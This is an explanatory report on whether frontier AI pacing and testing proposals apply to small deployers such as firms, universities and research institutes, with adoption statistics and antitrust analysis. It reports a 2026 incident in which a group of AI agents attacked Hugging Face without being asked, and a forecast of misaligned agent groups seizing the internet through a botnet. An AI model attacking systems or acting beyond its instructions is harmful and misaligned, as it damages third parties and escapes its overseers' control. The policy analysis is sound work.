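# Do frontier AI governance proposals apply to small and mid-scale AI deployments?

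## Frontier AI rules and the institutions that run smaller systems

Frontier AI governance covers the laws, company commitments and proposals that deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies argued for testing by outsiders and for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Most organisations that use AI don't build frontier models. A hospital, regional bank, town council or accountancy practice rents or downloads a model and uses it for its own tasks. Whether arguments about frontier developers also apply to these organisations has no single answer, partly because the organisations differ so much.

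### How an organisation comes to run a model

A developer trains an AI model, while a deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services, whoever trained the model. One organisation can do both, but most deployers have never trained a model.

A model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the output is useful. Control over the model depends in large part on where those numbers are stored. A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The supplier can watch for misuse, change the model, raise the price or withdraw it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run them, and the developer then has no technical means of monitoring or recalling that copy.

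Renting suits the way smaller firms already buy computing. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that in 2025, 52% of the EU's small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and 85% of large businesses bought cloud services, which are computing resources hosted by a third party.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. For example, a law school might fine-tune a general model on court judgments. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code, sending messages or editing files, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text.

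Legislators often pick out frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For models of the usual design, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model of 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP that European and American legislators have set.

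Suppose that one GPU (the type of chip that does most of this work) sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training run would then take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, which is three months on 2,000 GPUs or 62 years on a single server with eight. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the eight-GPU server could in theory finish in about four hours. An organisation that could never train such a model can therefore still alter one. Training compute also does not indicate how many people will later use a model, or for what.

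### Three measures of "small"

People who call an AI deployment small may be referring to the capability of the model, the size of the organisation (its staff and budget), or the scale of use. Scale of use covers the number of users and agents and their permissions, meaning what the system can read, change or send without human approval. A deployment can be small by one of these measures and large by another. A ten-person firm can rent one of the strongest models on sale, and a ministry with 20,000 staff can run a weak model that sorts incoming post.

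Four invented institutions, none of which exists, make the combinations concrete.

An accountancy firm with 40 staff pays for seats on a hosted frontier model. The accountants use it to draft letters and summarise tax guidance, and a person reads everything before the firm sends it out. The firm and its use of the model are both small in scale, but the model is as capable as any on the market.

A software company with 60 staff also rents its model, a coding agent that can change the live systems its customers are using. The two firms have nearly the same number of staff, but the model's permissions matter more here than the number of users. A wrong answer at the accountancy firm stays on a screen until someone notices it, while a wrong action by the agent may immediately affect every customer.

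A university runs an open-weight model on one eight-GPU server and fine-tunes it for its researchers. The university is a large employer, but its computing set-up is small. No supplier runs the model for it, so it has to handle monitoring, access limits and updates itself.

A research institute trains its own model, with the 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of the calculation above, so it is the only developer among the four. If its model trails the frontier by a couple of years, the institute is small in capability compared with the leading companies, but not in resources, since it can arrange 4.4 million GPU-hours.

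### How many firms use AI, and how much

Official statistics group firms by number of employees, so they measure organisational size well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of US firms used AI in the period that ended on 3 May 2026. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, a private dashboard of the same Census data, shows a similar difference by firm size up to 9 August, with roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

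Eurostat reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 13% a year earlier. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten staff use AI in 2026, up from 26% in 2025, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the federal statistics office. Use there rose in every size class, with the largest increase among large firms.

| Place and date | Smaller firms | Medium-sized firms | Firms with 250 or more staff | All firms surveyed | Source |
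|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, spring 2026 | under 20% (1–4 staff) | 32% (100–249 staff) | 37% | 19.8% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| EU, 2025 | 19% (all SMEs) | included in the SME figure | 55% | 20% | Eurostat |
| Germany, 2026 | 33% (10–49 staff) | 49% (50–249 staff) | 73% | 37% | Destatis |

Differences between the surveys probably explain part of the twofold gap in AI use between German and US firms in the table. The German survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, while more than half of US firms have fewer than five. This cannot explain the whole gap, which is just as wide among firms with 250 or more staff. The survey questions probably account for some of it. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, while Destatis counts particular technologies, including speech recognition. Before November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only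 about AI used in producing goods or services, so older US figures are not comparable with these.

Other US estimates are far higher. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Firms with 250 or more staff make up 0.9% of US firms but account for 56.2% of employment, so they have little effect on a plain count of firms but make up most of a count weighted by employment. Allen thinks this explains a considerable share of the gap.

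Given the adoption figures, I would find that explanation less convincing if it stood alone. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper on Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

Weighting therefore accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the remaining 46 points must come from other differences Allen lists, such as question wording and who in the firm answers. For a question about institutions, the unweighted count of firms is the better measure.

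AI use varies by sector as well as by company size. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, published on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, reports that more than 60% of information and communication companies, which include software developers, used AI in 2025, as did 40% of professional and scientific firms. In construction, transport and hospitality, the share was generally below 12%. The hypothetical software company and accountancy firm are therefore in sectors where AI use is most common.

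Evidence on the scale of use is more limited, and it suggests that use is modest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. An Ipsos survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation found that half of workers at small businesses use AI, but only 6% of those users automate workflows with minimal human involvement (MHL News, *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*). A Eurobarometer survey of SMEs and somewhat larger firms found that 42% used AI or software that helps to manage staff, but respondents described only 2% of decisions as fully automated (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*).

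Agents are more common than those figures might suggest. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its US small-business programme in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). That rate says little about small firms in general, because owners who sign up for a business course are not typical, but the survey is more informative about how those who use AI use it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of the AI users rely on standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, 18% use agents and 12% have custom-built tools, while 73% pay nothing or less than $100 a month. These shares are approximate because the article mixes figures for rural owners with figures for all owners. They suggest that the accountancy firm is the ordinary case and that the software company belongs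 to a sizeable minority. None of these figures separates firms using a frontier model from firms using a weaker one, or shows what an agent has permission to change.

### When an argument carries over

An argument applies to an institution only if its premises hold there. A simple argument for outside testing starts from the premise that a model could help someone cause grave harm. The organisation that holds the model decides whether to release it, and has a commercial reason to judge it favourably. Outsiders should therefore test the model before release.

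The premise about harm may well be true for the accountancy firm, since it uses a frontier model. But the firm has no say over the model's release, and any test it commissioned would probably add little to what the supplier could already find out. The software company has no say over release either, but it decides what its agent may access or change, and it has a reason to grant permissions freely because each one saves staff time. Much of the argument therefore applies to the software company, with lower stakes, if "release" is replaced by "permission to change live systems".

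The university's case is less clear. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves, so earlier test results may no longer apply, but the original weights are already public, and securing the university's copy would not take them away from anyone else. The research institute, by contrast, decides whether to release its model, so the argument there depends on whether a model two years behind the frontier can still help someone do grave harm.

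A conclusion can still be right when one of the reasons given for it is false. The accountancy firm still has good reason to check the model's work, because its clients rely on the figures. An institution's small size defeats an argument only if one of the premises depends on size. Often one does, even if it is unstated. For example, a call for testing depends on somebody having the staff, access and money to test. The hard cases are institutions that face a real risk but lack these resources.

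### Four ways a proposal can reach an institution

A proposal can apply to an organisation in several senses, the most obvious being that it imposes a legal duty. A statute binds anyone who fits its definitions, even if the reasoning behind it does not make sense for that organisation. The research institute would first check the compute threshold, and the accountancy firm what the law requires of deployers.

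A supplier can also pass its obligations on to customers. If a law or voluntary commitment requires the developer of a hosted model to control misuse, the developer may write identity checks, usage limits or monitoring into its customers' contracts. The 60-person software company could then lose access to some functions, even if no legislator had considered firms of its size. The university runs downloaded weights, so it would face such conditions only in the model's licence, where the licensor would have trouble enforcing them.

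Some proposals contain practices worth adopting even where nobody requires them. The software company could test an agent in an isolated copy of its systems before using it on the real ones, and keep a log of what the agent does. There is room to adopt such practices, since about 74% of the AI-using owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees use AI, as The Tribune reports.

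Finally, a proposal can indirectly affect the price or availability of AI. If developers hold back a model, the accountancy firm has to wait for it like everyone else, even though the reasons for the delay have nothing to do with accountancy. Uncertainty about the law may also discourage firms from using AI. Destatis found that among German firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 60% gave unclear legal consequences as a reason and 36% gave cost. The figure does not show which laws worried them, but a firm that cannot tell whether a rule covers it may avoid adopting AI even when the rule does not apply.

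## The developers' case for slowing the frontier

The most detailed case for slowing down comes from inside the industry. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for mandatory testing of frontier models. By September he also wanted developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and in November he outlined a law requiring this. Employees of several AI companies had signed a letter on the same theme in July. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, published its own version on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's outline.

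### The argument in five premises

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, does not set out his argument as a list, but it comes down to five premises:

1. AI is speeding up its own development and could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
2. A group of AI agents with greater capabilities than today's, and the same degree of misalignment, could do catastrophic damage. (Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended.)
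3. Developers can spend extra time on alignment and testing, which would greatly reduce that risk.
4. No company can easily slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it.
5. Outsiders must be able to verify that a company really is holding back.

He concludes that frontier companies should slow down together, with government support and with outside evaluators in their offices.

The opening premise refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this process. In his November essay, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he calls handing the whole process over to AI "dangerous and ill-advised" and adds that AI could not yet manage it without people.

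The fear of catastrophic damage rests largely on one event. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was minor, but Amodei imagines agents that are equally misaligned and more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Someone could accept everything investigators found about the July attack and still dispute this forecast, for example by expecting defences to improve over the same months.

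Amodei thinks that as recently as 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause, researchers could not have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so there was little dangerous behaviour to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

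Anthropic's recent delay gives some idea of what more time can achieve. The company has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Time reliably helps with a backlog of security flaws, but it is less clear that a year or two would bring similar progress on alignment. The blogger thezvi, who supports much of the plan, objects that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build advanced AI safely at all.

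A developer can slow down alone, but not easily. Anthropic delayed its model alone, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The difficulty is that a company that waits loses ground to its competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks, so it couldn't do this many times.

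Once holding back puts a company at a disadvantage, it has reason to suspect that the others are only pretending to do it, and it can't check from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The article uses this to argue against a treaty with China, since satellites can't measure a rate of self-improvement the way they can count missiles. Within one country, where a government can require access, the same fact is a reason to put evaluators inside the companies.

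The argument depends more on the premise that extra time leads to safer models than on the premise that AI is speeding up its own development. If extra time did not make models safer, slowing down would only postpone the danger. Models would still become more capable without AI speeding up its own development, so the danger would still arrive, but later.

### From three steps to a draft law

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, like an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law may forbid such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try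 to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Diario TI describes what they would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. It also reports serious incidents.
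2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
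5. **Pacing.** Regulators can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

Much of this concerns what happens inside a company before outsiders can use the model, whereas the June proposals were mainly about release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to keep unsafe ones off the market. The shift follows from the developers' argument, because a model can help build its successor, or attack someone during a test, without ever being released. It also makes the proposals less relevant to ordinary deployers, most of whom have no training runs to inspect.

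Anthropic is trying out a shorter version of the waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that for 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research on making later models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed that internal use is safe. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the wait is meant to act like a nuclear reactor's control rod, keeping the automated loop from accelerating without supervision.

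A made-up example shows why a fixed wait could matter. Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the last. The rounds then last 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and so on. Any number of these rounds adds up to less than 12 months, so in theory an unlimited number would fit into a year. If no round can take less than two months, the rounds last 6, 3, 2 and 2 months, and only three finish within the year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

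Chip shortages and the time experiments take would slow a real company long before it reached 26 rounds. Staff could also keep working with older models during the wait. The rule therefore does little to slow development at its present speed and mainly guards against a future in which each generation of models follows the last within weeks.

The preference for capability thresholds over compute caps concerns one of two ways a law can use compute. A law can use training compute to decide which developers it covers, as Amodei proposed in June. It can also cap the compute a developer may use, an option he now rejects for pacing. A cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. If methods become twice as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what used to take 2 × 10²⁶. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates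 AI models, who thinks such gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

Capability thresholds have a practical drawback that would affect small developers most. The hypothetical research institute, for example, can calculate its training compute before it starts, but it can't be sure what its model will be able to do until after training and testing. The November essay proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency, so nobody can yet say how far below them the institute's model would fall.

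### The employees' letter and OpenAI's essay

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for less. Reece (2026), who quotes it on his blog, lists employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies among the signatories. They write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The letter doesn't specify when anyone should use that option. It addresses a wider audience than Amodei's draft law and doesn't make anyone responsible for enforcement.

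OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, is addressed to frontier developers. It proposes evolving limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people, and a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Altman and Brockman want the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

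To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published the company's own figures as a first step.

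Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, which is a large limitation. On OpenAI's graph, as thezvi reads it, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Scores also depend on a developer's training data and how it splits text into tokens, so comparing companies is difficult. A university that fine-tunes a downloaded model would learn little from perplexity about whether the model had become more dangerous.

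The two November essays differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants regulators who can stop a training run. OpenAI's essay names no enforcer and ends with a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make". According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said in September that he would welcome a federal framework but that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law.

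Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, given how much money its leaders stand to make. Amodei shares some of this concern. In a passage from his November essay that thezvi quotes, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Twelve days before both essays came out, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice. Amodei's waiting period partly answers this, since a regulator could at least write it down as a rule. OpenAI's thresholds are much less definite, and Altman called the limits on superintelligence a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Some politicians think neither company goes far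 enough. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Anthropic's main evidence comes from its own engineers. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that they ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems.

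The main doubt is whether more code means faster progress. In September 2026, the month of Amodei's first pacing essay, Anthropic itself found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is consistent with the figures for code. If writing code takes up 40% of the work on a new model and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. For the same eightfold gain to double the overall pace, coding would have to make up at least 57% of the work. Faster coding does not shorten the time spent choosing experiments, waiting for their results and getting chips.

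Some critics go further and suspect a commercial motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who says the big AI companies are all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. The article also notes that Anthropic issued its warning days after filing for a stock-market listing. The timing is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

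OpenAI's perplexity figures are a step in that direction. They show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 after a long flat stretch, which thezvi takes as a further sign that progress is accelerating. Toby Ord, whom he cites, worries that the graph's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Even if the improvement is real, the graph can't show how much of it came from AI and how much from larger training runs or better ideas from people.

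The best reply to the doubters is that the argument holds even if the speed-up so far is 1.5 rather than a doubling. The share of work that AI can do is growing, and a government that waited for proof of a sustained doubling might have little time left to pass a law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated the risk.

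This reply works for the modest claim that AI helps noticeably and will probably help more. The September essay makes a stronger claim, that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that AI itself is the main reason. That claim fits poorly with Anthropic's own finding, so the case for preparing a speed limit is better than the case that one is overdue.

### Whom the authors want to regulate

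None of these authors asks a hospital or an accountancy firm to slow down. Diario TI reports that Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, not to smaller ones. Mynavi News describes the target slightly more broadly, as companies whose AI is at or near the frontier. The difference could matter to a developer a few months behind the leaders, but probably not to the research institute, which is two years behind.

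The June proposals had a similar scope. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published with Amodei's essay would cover only developers above certain thresholds for both training compute and either revenue or research spending.

The scope is also limited to a few kinds of harm. In June Amodei wanted tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would be able to block a model only on these grounds. They don't cover a model that misreads a tax rule or a bank's system that treats two similar loan applicants differently.

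In the June essay, Amodei writes that for "downstream applications of AI", in contrast to AI itself, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing important risks. This is easy to misread as a call to leave deployers unregulated, because people who write about AI policy often use "downstream" for companies that build on or use somebody else's model.

The downstream applications he means are fields that AI may accelerate, such as biomedicine, energy and materials science. His main example is the approval of new drugs, which typically takes seven to eight years in the US and the EU. He would like the agencies to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments once the simulations work. A hospital's use of a model to summarise patient records is not a downstream application in this sense, so his remark doesn't settle what the hospital owes its patients.

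The comparison with aviation is more helpful here, although Amodei doesn't take it this far. The FAA certifies both aircraft designs and the airlines that fly them. An airline doesn't repeat the manufacturer's tests, but it has its own duties, such as training crews and maintaining its aircraft. A similar division for AI would leave tests for biological weapons to the developer and hold the deployer responsible for how it uses the model.

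Amodei's view of liability is at least compatible with that. In the November essay, as thezvi quotes it, he wants existing liability law to stay in force and responsibility to depend on fault. He is writing about AI companies, but under a fault-based rule a careless deployer would also bear some of the responsibility.

### Testing the premises on the four institutions

The developers' argument may apply beyond the cases it was written for, so its premises are worth testing on the four invented institutions. Where nobody trains a successor model, the premise about self-improvement fails, and the premise that it is hard to slow down alone becomes much weaker. The other premises still apply, but less strongly, and mainly where an agent can act without approval.

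Self-improvement requires a loop in which each model helps to build the next. The 60-person software company has no such loop. Its coding agent may greatly speed up work on an invoicing program, but a better invoicing program doesn't make the next version of the agent more capable. The accountancy firm is even further from having such a loop. A 90-day wait before using a new model to build its successor wouldn't affect either business, since neither does this.

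The university comes closer, because it could have its model write examples for the next round of fine-tuning. Each round might improve the model somewhat on the university's own tasks, though the downloaded model would probably limit the gains. The research institute trains models from scratch and can use AI to write the code, but it is two years behind, so working faster only helps it catch up to the frontier. More importantly for the institute, its future models may be able to do what frontier models can do now. If the frontier speeds up, each of the institute's new models will also improve more on the last, and the institute should expect to need stronger tests for each one.

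The damage a misaligned agent can do depends on what it can reach, which varies a great deal among the four. The accountancy firm's model only drafts text for people to read, so it cannot attack anybody. The software company's agent has access to live systems and could damage every customer's data. That would be serious for the customers and might put the company out of business, but it would be far less harmful than a botnet that takes over the internet.

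The supplier of a hosted model can also cut off an agent that misbehaves. The university has no such supplier, although one eight-GPU server can run only a limited number of agents. The research institute could use an older model to run many more agents on the 2,000 GPUs it can arrange for training. The premise therefore partly holds for the institute, but it is unknown how much harm a large group of agents with two-year-old capabilities could do.

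Extra time is useful to all four, but for different reasons. A frontier company spends it on research that nobody else can do yet. The software company could spend two weeks testing a new model on an isolated copy of its systems before giving it access to the live ones. This resembles Anthropic's 14-day rule, but it mainly benefits the company's own customers.

Fine-tuning might take the university four hours and proper testing several days, so even a careful university would wait only as long as its tests took. The accountancy firm has no such tests to run. If it delays an upgrade for a few months, other customers will find some of the faults first, which helps the firm but produces no new knowledge about alignment. The research institute can use anything frontier companies have published about models of similar strength.

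Smaller institutions could also benefit from the time gained if frontier companies slow down. Infobae's *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026) highlights a passage in the September essay about giving the public more time to deliberate over how society uses AI, though it notes that the idea takes up little space there. Hospitals and town councils need that time as much as anyone, since they have to write policies and train staff for systems that change every few months. They therefore have a reason to support a slowdown at the frontier, which wouldn't require them to slow down themselves.

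Frontier developers find it hard to slow down alone because they are in a race whose leaders are months apart. The accountancy firm is not in such a race. It loses some time to its rivals if it keeps a person checking every letter, but it can do this without coordinating the profession or getting an exemption from competition law. The software company is under more pressure, because a competitor that gives its agent more freedom may release new features sooner. It can still restrict its agent on its own, and some customers may prefer a supplier that does. The university has even less reason to hurry. The research institute could stop training altogether, but this would have little effect on its rivals and so would do almost nothing to slow the frontier.

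Outside verification matters when people rely on a promise they can't check. Frontier companies need it because each is asked to trust its competitors. None of the four institutions has promised competitors anything, but their clients and customers rely on them. The software company's customers can't see what its agent has permission to change, so they have good reason to ask for logs or an independent review, though a permanent on-site evaluator would be excessive for a company of 60 people.

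The accountancy firm's clients mostly need to know that a qualified person has checked the figures, which the firm can promise in its contract. The university's case is partly easier than a frontier company's, since any outsider can download and test the original model, but outsiders can test the fine-tuned version only if the university gives them access. Of the four, only the research institute could have outsiders test a new model before its first release. Even there, the evaluators would mainly look for dangerous capabilities, because there is no slowdown pact whose terms they could check.

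## What a slowdown would do to smaller firms and their customers

Amodei's draft law would leave smaller firms free to develop and use AI at their own pace, but it could still affect their business. Some compete with the frontier companies, and many more buy from them. The competitors mostly fear that a slowdown would protect whichever company is ahead when it starts.

### The fear that leaders would stay leaders

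WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report from September 2026, quotes David Bellamy, who thinks that under an industry-wide freeze the company with the strongest model at the time would dominate the market. Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools and has backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

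Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that smaller rivals that can no longer compete on quality have to sell to a leader or close. The San Francisco company Perplexity distrusts any company that asks for regulation protecting its own market position. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto startup Cohere, warned that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would favour the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity and Cohere compete with the leaders, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, as Amodei does.

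The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the leaders spend so much on training partly because they fear falling behind, and that pacing would let them spend less without that fear while newcomers would have to pay for compliance. The magazine reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. By comparison, the hypothetical research institute's entire training run would cost about $11 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

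A regulator wouldn't need to ask the institute for an evaluation on Anthropic's scale. But some costs, such as legal advice and secure access for evaluators, don't shrink in proportion to the developer's size. This part of the objection is sound, and the obvious remedy is to exempt companies below a certain size.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The "privately coordinated" action Frosst describes raises a legal problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the only two bakers in a town agree to bake half as much bread, prices rise and customers have nowhere else to go. If the bakers instead agree to stop improving their bread, customers pay the same price for a worse loaf than competition would have given them. The law allows either baker to do these things alone, because the other can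 then win the dissatisfied customers.

The law firm Holland & Knight explains that US courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. Price fixing and bare limits on output are illegal per se, meaning a court doesn't ask whether they did harm. For other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

An agreement between companies simply to slow down could count as a limit on output, and a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. Embedded evaluators require no agreement between competitors.

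Safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Holland & Knight cite, the society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

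Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September, in *Buist v. Anthropic*. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous". *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the harm they claim as a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same monthly price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

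The plaintiffs have to prove there was an agreement. They rely heavily on public statements, such as Altman's post that he agreed with Amodei about pacing. But Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step of Amodei's plan, the evaluators, which a company can take alone. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives have met regularly since July, which would be better evidence if they could show that the group discussed how fast to develop models. Damages would also be hard to prove, because the plaintiffs concede that no effect on products is visible yet, and a court would have to put a price on improvements that never happened.

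The case is still at an early stage. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoke arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself from the suit. That ruling doesn't settle whether competitors may slow down together.

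The suit threatens only one part of the pacing plan, voluntary coordination between companies, for which Amodei himself asked the government to grant a narrow waiver. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Anthropic could therefore keep its six-week delay, and Congress could still pass Amodei's draft law.

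In another lawsuit, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California state court on 12 November to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A court-ordered slowdown would avoid the problem of private agreement, but it would bind only the five defendants. Cohere and Bellamy's institute could carry on and might catch up.

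### Who catches up depends on whom the rule binds

Others predict the opposite of Bellamy, that followers will catch up. This prediction comes up most often in arguments about China. Some opponents of a US slowdown told NPR's readers that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. The same reasoning applies to any developer that keeps going while the leaders wait.

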